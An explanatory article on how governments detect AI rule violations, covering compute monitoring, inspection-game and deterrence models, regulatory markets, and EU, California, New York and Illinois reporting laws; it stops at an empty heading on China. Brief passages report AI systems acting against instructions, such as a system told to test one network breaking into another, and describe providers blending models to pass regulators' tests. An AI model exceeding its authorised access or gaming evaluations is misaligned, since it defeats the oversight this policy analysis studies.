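# Detection ability and government control over AI

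## What must a government be able to see in order to control AI?

Government control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of a public authority to decide what kinds of AI people may build and how AI systems may act, and to enforce those decisions. Laws, licences and treaties set the rules, and detection is how the authority learns that someone has broken one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that if a law requires safety measures when a firm builds an advanced AI system, courts can punish a violation only if legal authorities know about it.

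States face the same problem with each other. Checking that a party keeps a rule without relying on its word is usually called verification in that setting. A regulator who deals only with domestic firms has an easier job. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of human extinction from AI, argues in its *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements that such firms are less adversarial than rival states and less willing to break the law, so some of the tools meant for treaties would be overkill at home.

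### Chips, compute and data centres

The AI systems at issue are models, which are large files of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training produces or changes the weights by running huge amounts of data through the model. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Both use compute, the processing power of computer chips. Large models are trained and run on thousands of specialised AI chips wired together in data centres, which are industrial buildings with heavy power supply and cooling.

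A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Engineers measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by its FLOP per second, so dividing the first by the second gives the length of the run. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. Sastry and colleagues mention a machine with 20,000 H100s, which they estimate draws more than 25 megawatts. If the chips sustain 40% of peak speed, the machine performs 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor revoked, required American companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This is an example of a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule requires reporting, a licence or a halt.

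A training run takes far more compute than a single inference, but popular services answer so many requests that most AI compute is used for inference. Most chips that run models can also train them, so the operator of a data center full of AI chips can always plausibly say they are for inference.

### Undeclared sites, forbidden uses and disobedient systems

An authority that enforces rules on AI may have to detect three different things. One is an undeclared computing facility. Inspectors may have to search a whole country without knowing whether such a facility exists. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it has no hidden team or site takes a great deal of evidence of many kinds. If the total stock of AI chips is roughly known, every chip that inspectors account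 for reduces the maximum possible size of a hidden project, although secret chip production would make the count unreliable.

Detecting the forbidden use of chips at a known location is a different problem. The authority knows where the chips are and may know how many there are, but it does not know what they are computing. For example, a company with permission to run a finished model may be training a new one.

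A government must also be able to see when AI systems act against their instructions. This can happen even when the operator has obeyed every rule and the chips are where the register lists them. For example, a system told to test one computer network may break into another, as happened more than once in 2026. Developers commonly train their models on a written specification of good behaviour, but MIRI calls these specifications "far from reliable". Inspecting the model itself does not yet solve the problem. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* says that many properties of advanced models are hard to verify directly, even for their own developers. Evidence of disobedience therefore has to come mostly from watching how systems behave.

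Nuclear inspectors have long worked with a similar division. In states that have accepted its full inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect three things: diversion of declared material at declared facilities, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Until the 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on declared sites. After undeclared material and activities came to light at undeclared locations in some of the states it was inspecting, it began to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This precedent covers hidden sites and forbidden uses, but not disobedient AI systems, because nuclear material does not act on its own.

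### From a trace to a response

An authority can enforce a rule only if violations leave a trace. Someone has to collect the trace, recognise what it means and attribute it to a particular actor. The authority then has to act in time to make a difference.

Suppose a country forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP without a licence. A data centre with 20,000 H100s has a permit for inference only, and in March one of its customers starts an unlicensed training run there that will take 145 days. If the centre keeps no record of the jobs its chips perform, inspectors may have nothing to examine. If it keeps good records, the inspectorate still needs a legal right to ask for them. Even with that right, an official may read the records in April and mistake the run for ordinary customer work. A better-trained official may recognise the run but not know which of the centre's forty customers is responsible,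 because the records do not link jobs to names. Even if the records include names, the ministry may spend until September on hearings, by which time the run will have ended and the customer will have the model.

The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of the chances of its links, each taken on the condition that the earlier ones held:

P(control) = P(trace) × P(collection) × P(recognition) × P(attribution) × P(timely action)

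If five links each work nine times in ten, the whole chain works about 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). If the first four links were perfect but the ministry acted in time in only one case out of five, the chain would work 20% of the time, and better satellites or sensors could not raise that figure.

Failures of attribution have large effects outside AI. Harack and colleagues suggest that they partly explain why cyber attacks are widespread while wars between states are very rare. When one country invades another, everyone knows at once who did it, and the invader expects a response. The victim of a cyber attack often cannot identify the attacker, so the threat of punishment does little to deter attacks.

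Inspectors who recognize a violation must also convince people outside the inspectorate. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recalls the "Yellow Rain" affair, in which the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The administration failed to win support for the charge, and many American allies concluded that they could not trust its evidence. Roberts offers another possible explanation, that allies may find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it.

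### Error rates and delay

The detection probability is the chance that someone notices a violation within a stated period. A method with a 10% chance of exposing a violation in any one month has a 72% chance (1 − 0.9^12) of exposing it within a year, but only a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) over the roughly five months of the training run above.

The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that a method flags as violations, and the base rate is the share of all cases that are violations. When violations are rare, even a good method can produce mostly false alarms. If ten of 1,000 data centres are in violation, a method with a detection probability of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would flag nine of the ten violators and about 50 of the 990 innocent sites, so only about 15% of its alarms would be real. With base rate b, detection probability d and false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms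 that are real is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f). An inspectorate with staff for only twenty visits a year could not check all the flagged sites in this example. It could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but this would usually lower d as well as f.

Arms controllers have never expected verification to be certain. US Secretary of State George Shultz recommended a missile treaty with the Soviet Union in 1988 even though, he testified, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) likewise aims to provide credible assurance and does not claim to provide absolute assurance.

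Detection lag is the time between a violation and the moment the responsible authority learns of it. A long lag is tolerable for many offences. A tax office that discovers an evasion after four years, for example, can still collect the money. A finished AI model is different because it is a file that its owner, or a thief, can copy and pass on at almost no cost. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training did, perhaps a few dozen chips for the large models of 2024, by Sastry and colleagues' estimate. During training, the authority can shut down the machine and prevent the model from being completed. Afterwards, it would have to find every copy. Even one copy may be enough for serious harm, for instance if someone uses it to design a new pathogen and the design then spreads.

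Nuclear safeguards face a similar time limit, which the IAEA calls conversion time. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces the agency's definition, which is the time it takes to turn nuclear material into the metallic components of an explosive device. Inspectors who learn of a diversion later than that have lost their best chance to stop it, although a bomb component is still a single object that somebody can seize.

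Finding a forbidden model late still has some value. The authority can punish the offender, and it can obstruct large-scale use, because serving a model to the public at that scale takes thousands of chips. The acceptable delay also depends on what the authority is looking for. A large data centre takes many months to build and a large model takes months to train, while a disobedient AI system may do its damage within hours.

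### Why most proposals start from compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that leaving AI development alone and policing only harmful uses, as governments do with most products, would not be enough for the gravest risks, because nobody can reliably find all the copies of a model once it exists. They therefore focus on the inputs to development, which are compute, data, algorithms (the methods and code) and skilled staff. They rate each input, along with the finished model, on four properties: whether outsiders can detect it, whether its holder can keep others from using it, whether anyone can measure it, and whether only a few firms supply it.

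| Ratings by Sastry and colleagues | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Staff | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Finished model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute scores highly because it is physical. A large AI data centre can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and require permits and a large allocation of power. A chip that one customer is using is not available to another, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. The supply is also concentrated. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a single manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the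 Dutch firm ASML makes.

The other inputs are harder to control. Data and algorithms are very easy to copy once they are public, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Monitoring skilled people conflicts with privacy and freedom of association, and nobody has a good way to measure talent.

These ratings are specialists' judgements, not measurements, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on deep learning, an especially compute-intensive branch of AI, biases the analysis towards compute. Even if one accepts the ratings, the case for monitoring compute has gaps. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models it holds. MIRI calls training compute a "useful, though imperfect" proxy for what a model can do, and some specialised models achieve impressive results with little compute. Most importantly, monitoring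 compute helps against undeclared sites and forbidden uses but does much less against disobedient systems, which may be running on a few legal chips.

### Sight or will

According to one of two views, government control over AI is limited mainly by what governments can see. Harack and colleagues argue that an agreement is unlikely to change what states do if nobody can detect a breach. They cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states concluded only after taking decades to solve the problem of verification. If this view is right, spending on inspectors, sensors and tamper-resistant chips increases government control fairly directly.

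The other view is that control is limited by the willingness and power to act. The classic statement is by Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, examined the likelihood that the risk of detection deters a violator only if he fears consequences that outweigh his gains. "Detecting violations is not enough," he wrote the next year, in the essay that Roberts revisited four decades later. Iklé separated responses that merely restore the earlier military balance from responses that go further and punish. A cheat who expects only restoration has little to lose, because he gains if he goes undetected and is back where he started if he is caught. Roberts found a further weakness in the coalitions that are supposed to punish violators. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation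 Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq. Both cases were notorious, so a lack of information does not explain the indifference.

States can agree to a rule without being able to verify that others follow it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, and states accepted it anyway, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. How much a government needs to detect seems to depend on how much undetected violations could harm it. Detection ability also depends on political will, and a government may be unable to detect violations because it chose years earlier not to build the tools. Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules about data-centre computing within a few years of serious effort, but that without political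 will AI computations will stay "largely unverifiable".

Individual failures are easier to sort. Better detection would not have helped an authority that knew of a violation in time and did nothing, but it might have been enough for one that was ready to act and learned of the violation too late.

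## How does the chance of being caught change what developers do?

Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if he fears consequences larger than his gains. Economists who study crime have expressed this idea mathematically. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds that of using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this account, people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, though their basic motivation may be the same. The assumption probably fits a company better than a burglar, since companies routinely estimate what a project will cost and return.

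### Becker's condition

Suppose a developer would gain G from an unlicensed training run. The authority catches violators with probability p, and when it does so it takes away the gain and imposes a penalty F. The developer's expected payoff is (1 − p)G − pF. If the developer cares only about its average profit, it will refrain when this payoff is negative, which happens when

p(G + F) > G, or p > G / (G + F)

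With a gain of $1 billion and a penalty of $1.5 billion, the detection probability has to exceed 1/2.5, or 40%.

The authority may be unable to take the gain away, because by the time of the judgment the developer may have copied the model, sold access to it or used it to build a better one. The expected payoff is then G − pF, and p has to exceed G/F for the fine to deter the developer. In the same example, that threshold is 67%. A fine smaller than the gain would not deter this developer even if detection were certain.

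### Certainty against severity

An authority can deter violations by catching more violators or by punishing them more heavily. The table shows the smallest fine that deters a developer who stands to gain $1 billion from a violation.

| Detection probability | Fine needed if the authority takes the gain | Fine needed if the developer keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9 billion | $10 billion |
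| 40% | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 60% | $0.67 billion | $1.67 billion |
| 90% | $0.11 billion | $1.11 billion |

Becker reasoned that raising the probability of conviction costs more because it requires more police, courts and equipment. Increasing the fine set by law costs almost nothing. In theory, then, the cheapest policy is to inspect rarely and threaten very large fines.

Becker noted, however, that people with judicial experience commonly believe a change in the probability of punishment affects the number of offences more than a change in its size, and that none of the prominent theories of crime explained why. The condition above suggests one possible reason. A higher chance of detection makes the violator more likely both to pay the fine and to lose the gain, while a heavier fine increases only the first loss. In the example, raising p by a tenth, from 40% to 44%, lowers the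 expected payoff from zero to minus $100 million. Raising the fine by a tenth, to $1.65 billion, lowers it only to minus $60 million. The two increases would have the same effect if the developer kept its gain even when caught.

### Inspectors who react

Becker's condition treats the probability of detection as independent of what people do, like the chance of rain. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) objected that policing depends on whether people break the law. He called the mistake of ignoring this the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who acted as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

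In the alternative model, the inspection game, an inspectorate decides each year whether to inspect a developer, and the developer decides whether to break the rules. Neither knows what the other will do. An inspection costs c and exposes any violation with probability d. If the inspectorate misses a violation, it suffers a loss L, from damage or blame.

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspectorate always inspects, the developer complies, so the inspections waste money. If the inspectorate then stops, the developer starts violating and the inspectorate has to resume inspections. The game is stable only in what game theorists call a mixed-strategy equilibrium, where each side chooses randomly between its two options, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

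Let q be the share of years with an inspection and v the share with a violation. Violating earns the developer G − qd(G + F) on average and complying earns it nothing, so the developer is indifferent when

q = G / (d(G + F))

Inspecting costs the inspectorate c + v(1 − d)L on average, and not inspecting costs it vL. These are equal when

v = c / (dL)

If the gain and fine are the same as before, and d = 80%, c = $40 million and L = $2 billion, the inspectorate inspects in 50% of years and the developer violates in 2.5% of years. The overall chance of catching a violation is q × d = 40%, which equals Becker's threshold.

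If the fine doubles to $3 billion, inspections fall to 31% of years, but violations stay at 2.5%, because the fine F appears only in the formula for the inspection rate q. Tsebelis proved this result for general payoffs. A heavier fine at first makes people more careful, but the police then notice fewer violations and inspect less, and people go back to offending at their old rate. He also showed that rewarding people for obeying the law has the same effect, since it too changes only the public's payoffs.

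Better detection reduces violations. If the detection probability, d, rises from 50% to 80%, the violation rate falls from 4% to 2.5%, and inspections fall from 80% of years to 50%. Halving the inspection cost, c, also halves the violation rate. In this model, spending money on sensors or on better records of what chips compute reduces violations more than a tougher penalty does.

The formulas hold only if d is greater than G/(G + F), which is 40% in the example. Below that threshold, even an inspection every year would not deter the developer. A heavier fine helps by lowering the threshold. An inspectorate that finds 30% of violations cannot deter the developer with a $1.5 billion fine, but it can with a $3 billion fine, which lowers the threshold to 25%.

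Tsebelis argued that fines still do not matter in equilibrium if the players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs, or if they copy whichever strategy has worked better so far. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) disputes this conclusion, using a model with a limited number of inspectors and citizens. The game also treats violation as all or nothing, whereas a real developer can violate a little or a lot, and a heavier fine may persuade it to violate less even if it does not stop.

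### Inspectors who commit in advance

The surprising result about fines depends on the inspectorate being free to inspect less often. Suppose a law obliges it to inspect in slightly more than half of all years, chosen at random, and the developer knows this. Violating would then lose money on average, so the developer complies every year. The inspectorate spends about $20 million a year (half of $40 million) and misses no violations, compared with an expected cost of vL, or $50 million a year, in the mixed equilibrium. If the fine were doubled, the law could set the inspection rate just above 31%, and the annual cost would fall to about $12.5 million. A heavier fine is therefore useful when the law fixes the inspection rate, because fewer inspections are needed for the same compliance.

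Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, proposed the Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds, as the natural description of regulators and AI firms. They cited a general result that the side that moves first does at least as well as it would in any equilibrium if both sides moved at once. Their framework has no detection rate, so a regulator cannot use it to decide how often to inspect. Solan and Zhao (2017), in *Optimal Dynamic Inspection*, studied a problem closer to the one an understaffed agency faces. Their inspector also commits first, but it watches two agents, can visit only one in each period, and tries to minimise violations over time.

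Such a commitment may be harder to keep than to make. If inspectors find nothing for several years, a finance ministry is likely to question their funding, and a cut would bring back the conditions of the original game.

### Detection in a race

A developer's gain from a violation also depends on its competitors. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a population of 100 developers who race each other in pairs, over a number of rounds, to build a dominant AI product. In each round, the two developers split 4 units of market income according to their speed, and the first to finish the race wins a prize of 10,000. Safe developers pay 1 unit per round for safety. Unsafe developers avoid this cost and, in the main example, work 1.5 times as fast, but they risk a disaster that wipes out all their earnings. They may also be caught in any round, in which case they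 earn nothing for that round. Over time, developers copy the strategies that earn the most.

In a short race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 units per round, far more than the market income of 4. Han and colleagues derived two thresholds for this case, where s is the speed of unsafe developers relative to safe ones. Developers are collectively better off if all of them are safe when the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 33% in the example. Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe behaviour spreads even though all developers would be better off if everyone were safe. With five developers in each race instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94%.

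Neither threshold depends on the chance of being caught. An unsafe developer that is caught loses one round of income but can still win the prize. Han and colleagues also tried taking away its market income in later rounds, and the results for the short race did not change. In Becker's terms, the developer keeps the gain and pays a fine that is tiny by comparison, so even certain detection could not deter it.

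In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers depend on market income and the chance of being caught becomes decisive. According to the model's formulas, without monitoring, developers who are always safe outcompete those who never are only if the risk of disaster exceeds 64%. If unsafe work has a 50% chance of discovery in every round, the always-safe developers win at any level of risk. Developers who begin safely and then copy their rival's last move need a risk of only 25% to outcompete never-safe developers without monitoring.

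Han and colleagues concluded that, in parts of the long race, less monitoring would raise social welfare by allowing faster innovation. They measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, and disasters in their model harm only the developer responsible or, in an extension, its rivals as well. Because this leaves out harm to the public, their conclusion is a weak argument for less monitoring.

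### A detection rate of 0.6

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model the same race with a different punishment. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to a fraction of the speed of safe companies. The company could then lose the prize, so the risk of being caught can deter unsafe development even in a short race.

They used this model to study regulatory markets, a 2019 proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield. Governments would set targets for AI safety and license private regulators, and every AI company would have to hire one. In the model, 50 regulators each choose whether to pay for good tools and staff, which give them some chance of catching an unsafe company, or to save the money and catch nobody. Companies can see how much effort a regulator makes before deciding how careful to be. This matters because deterrence depends on how likely developers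 think they are to be caught. An authority that improves its methods in secret may catch more violators, but it will not discourage any until developers learn of the improvement.

Bova and colleagues found that a detection rate of around 0.6 served society best when the regulator slowed offenders to half the safe speed and the prize was worth 100 units per round. At that rate, companies switched from unsafe to safe development at about the level of risk where society began to prefer safety. At lower rates, companies developed unsafely when society would have preferred safety, and at higher rates they were cautious when society, as the model defines it, would have gained more from speed.

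This figure depends on the punishment, so it is not a target for a real inspectorate. Bova and colleagues concluded that penalties can be lenient when the detection rate is high but must be harsh when it is low. As in the table of fines above, a developer who is almost certain to be caught has little expected gain left for a penalty to cancel. The researchers doubted that regulators could enforce the harshest penalty, a complete ban from AI development, against a powerful company, and pointed out that Microsoft still operates in the markets where it once faced antitrust penalties. The best detection rate also rises when the model includes damage to outsiders. If this damage is large, for instance a fifth of what society gains by getting new AI sooner, over-regulation becomes a minor concern, so the government can justify a higher rate.

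### Paying for catches

In simulations by Bova and colleagues, government bounties that paid private regulators only for catching unsafe companies failed almost completely. Good tools cost a regulator 1 unit more than poor ones. Once a regulator buys them, the companies it oversees behave safely, so it earns no bounties and loses the 1 unit. A regulator that doesn't buy them breaks even. Regulators learn to stop investing, companies notice, and unsafe development returns. The inspection game has the same flaw, because deterring unsafe behavior removes the incentive to invest in catching it.

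Bounties have other drawbacks that the model leaves out. A regulator paid for each violation it finds has a motive to exaggerate or invent violations, especially when companies are behaving well. Bounties also set regulators against the safety staff inside AI companies, whose cooperation they need. Bova and colleagues warned that a reputation system could act like a bounty if regulators won future business based on how many violations they had exposed.

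Bova and colleagues recommended "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every regulator a fixed amount and takes it back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour it should have found. The payment has to exceed 1 unit, the extra cost of good tools, or nobody will invest in them. With a payment of 1.2 units, a good regulator whose companies behave safely earns 0.2, and a poor one whose companies misbehave earns nothing. If companies are going to be unsafe whatever the regulator does, even good regulators lose money and stop investing. The researchers counted this as an advantage over a government agency with the same detection rate. In their model, the agency reduced risk further but also kept punishing companies when society would have preferred them to take risks.

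Vigilant incentives still require the government to monitor advanced AI systems itself, because it can take a payment back only if it discovers what the private regulator missed. If it cannot detect these failures, it will pay good and poor regulators alike. The model also does not cover collusion, although a company that expects a huge prize could offer a regulator more than the government does.

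### Developers who adapt to the test

In all these models, a violation has a given chance of being noticed. In practice, developers know what the authority measures and can shape their products accordingly. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, studied this with mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who know more than the rule-maker and act in their own interest. Their regulator cannot look inside an AI model and sees only its results on a limited sample of tests. They asked when this regulator can keep every non-compliant provider out of the market without driving away any compliant one.

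A regulator can sort providers perfectly only if every random blend of failing services also fails its rule (the set of failing test distributions must also be closed, a technical requirement). Many sensible rules do not meet this condition. Suppose a rule requires at least 80% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 95% and 70%, another scores 70% and 95%, and both fail. A service that uses each model for half of its requests scores 82.5% on both groups and passes, although neither model has improved. The regulator can prohibit such blends, but it cannot use test results alone to distinguish this service from an honest model that scores 82.5% on both groups, so the prohibition would exclude the honest provider too.

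Checklists are especially hard to enforce. Singh and colleagues showed that a regulator may be able to enforce each item perfectly but not the whole list, because a provider that fails any one item is non-compliant and the combined set of failures usually has gaps. The regulator can close the gaps in a way that disadvantages some compliant firms, or replace the rule with a similar one that has no such gaps, such as one based on a weighted average of accuracy across groups.

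For rules that do meet the condition, Singh and colleagues described a licence designed to discourage non-compliant providers from applying. A provider pays an entry fee and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results, up to a cap. The regulator sets the terms so that a non-compliant provider cannot expect to recover the fee. The regulator presumes non-compliance, and the provider must supply evidence against it. In one experiment, models had to distinguish land birds from water birds in photographs, and 95% of the water birds in the training data appeared against water. A model trained in the ordinary way tends to classify the birds by background, which the rule forbade. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the licence for this model never recovered the fee, while the licence for a model trained to rely less on the background reached the cap.

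A test that catches 90% of today's violators may catch far fewer after they have studied it, so an authority should estimate the detection rate against developers who are trying to pass. The guarantees in this work cover only providers who apply for a licence, calculate correctly and know how their own models behave, not undeclared developers, who never pay the fee.

### Fines a firm cannot pay, harm nobody can undo

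Becker's condition sets no upper limit on the fine F, but a company cannot pay more than it has. If a start-up has $200 million in assets and a chance to gain $1 billion, raising the fine above $200 million adds no deterrence. The detection probability p then has to exceed 1/1.2, or 83%, even if the authority can confiscate the gain. Rich companies are also hard to deter when the potential gain is very large. Against an expected gain of $50 billion, a $1.5 billion fine plus confiscation deters only if p exceeds 97%.

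An authority in this position can look for penalties that do not depend on the firm's wealth, such as prison for executives or the loss of a permit to operate AI chips. It can also inspect past offenders much more often than other firms. A firm may then comply to stay in the lightly inspected group, even if the fine for a single violation would not be enough to persuade it.

Becker wanted to minimise the total cost to society of offences, policing and punishment. *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* (Fleury 2019) explains that this implies an optimal amount of crime. That is reasonable for tax evasion or speeding, but much less so when the harm is irreversible. If a violation might help someone start a pandemic, one case may be too many, and no fine could compensate the victims.

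The inspection game also assumes that finding a violation prevents its harm, which is false if the developer has already finished and copied the model. Let h be the share of detections that come in time to prevent the harm. Inspecting then prevents less harm on average, and the equilibrium violation rate becomes c/(dhL). If only half of detections come in time, violations in the earlier example rise from 2.5% to 5% of years. Doubling the detection rate while halving the share of detections that come in time leaves the violation rate unchanged.

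### Guessed payoffs

Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these models. Han and colleagues used theory partly because data on AI races are hard to obtain, and they chose illustrative values for the prize, market income and costs. The advice can change completely with the inputs. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, Bova and colleagues assumed a disaster risk of around 50% and a fourfold speed advantage for careless firms. Under these assumptions, their regulatory market would mostly cause over-regulation. When they added large harms to outsiders, the case for regulation became much stronger.

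Smaller errors matter too. If the developer in the first example expects $3 billion from its violation but the authority believes it expects only $1 billion, the authority will aim for a detection probability a little above 40% when it needs 67%. Such errors are likely because the developer usually knows its own prospects better than the authority does.

The direction of an effect is more certain than its size. A higher detection rate discourages violations in Becker's model and in the inspection game, and it does so in the race models when the penalty is large enough to matter. The effect of heavier fines is less certain because it depends on whether inspectors respond by inspecting less.

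### False alarms and careful firms

In the models of Becker, Tsebelis and Han described so far, an innocent developer never pays a penalty. Real detection methods have a false-alarm rate f, and a careful developer then expects to lose fF. Obeying the law becomes less attractive, and the fine that deters a violator rises to

F > G(1 − p) / (p − f)

Suppose the false-alarm rate is 5% and a firm gains $1 billion by breaking the rules. If the detection probability is 60%, the authority needs a fine of about $730 million to deter violations, and an innocent firm expects to lose about $36 million. If the detection probability is 10%, the necessary fine rises to $18 billion and the innocent firm's expected loss to $900 million. Many careful firms would leave the business or the country rather than accept that risk. If the method flags innocent and guilty firms equally often, no fine deters violations.

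Combining rare detection with enormous fines is cheap to enforce, but a serious objection is that larger fines make every wrongful penalty more harmful. The policy is therefore tolerable only if the evidence is very accurate. Appeals and second inspections can reduce the rate of wrongful penalties, but they also delay the response.

### Developers who do not know

The threat of a fine can deter a developer from starting an unlicensed training run because the developer chooses whether to start one. A developer does not choose in the same sense whether its AI system ignores an instruction, and it may not find out when the system does. In such cases, the chance of being caught can affect only how hard the developer looks for faults beforehand.

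Suppose a system has a 10% chance of containing a serious hidden fault. If the fault is there, a test would find it half the time, and the developer could then repair it cheaply. If the fault remains, the authority has a 40% chance of discovering it and imposing a $1.5 billion fine. The test saves the developer 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $1.5 billion, or $30 million, on average, so it is worth running if it costs less than that. If the authority were twice as likely to discover the fault, the developer would be willing to spend twice as much on the test.

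This works only if the developer is liable for faults it did not know about. If the law punishes only developers that knew of a fault, then finding one through testing exposes the developer to a fine it would not otherwise face. A developer that cares only about profit would then prefer not to test.

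## What can governments see today?

In December 2026, most of what governments know about AI development comes from the developers. Laws in the European Union, California and China require companies to report on their own models, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Governments also learn from voluntary testing, employees who raise concerns and outside evaluators whom some companies have given access.

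### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, on the European market. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm, although the company can try to rebut this. The company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it. The machine with 20,000 H100s in the earlier example would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 15 days. If it were on a 145-day run to 10^26 FLOP, the notice would be due on day 29 at the latest, almost four months before the model was finished.

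Companies whose models carry systemic risk must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, protect the models against cyber threats and report serious incidents, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. Under the Act, companies must report incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

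The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could also recall a model "in extreme cases". The Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

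The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other, which also covered copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Some press reports differ from Mondaq's account and describe all 30 as subjects of a safety inquiry.

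Lawyers describe the legal force of these requests differently. Mondaq calls them binding and dates them to 29 August. Mätzler, who represents AI companies, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and gives their title as "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for some other requests under the Act, a company need not answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The Commission can evaluate a model itself if the replies are inadequate, whether or not the August requests are binding.

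The European Commission is still building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on what companies tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the Commission. Until the test environments are ready, officials will have to check most of the companies' replies against other documents or hire outside experts.

### California, New York and Illinois

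In the United States, state laws impose the binding duties to report on the most advanced models, known as frontier models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

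Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to enter a company or test a model. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

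New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and the same definition of an incident. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amendment, shortens the deadline to 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. Large developers must file a statement with this office naming their owners and contacts, and must share its running costs. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation.

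Illinois is the first state to require outside checks on AI developers' compliance, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Advocates had wanted such audits in the California and New York laws too. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 leaves time to train auditors.

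The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's framework requirements, not whether its models are safe, so a developer with a weak framework might pass. The state also receives only a redacted report. The developer keeps the full version for as long as it offers the model, plus five years.

### China's filing rules

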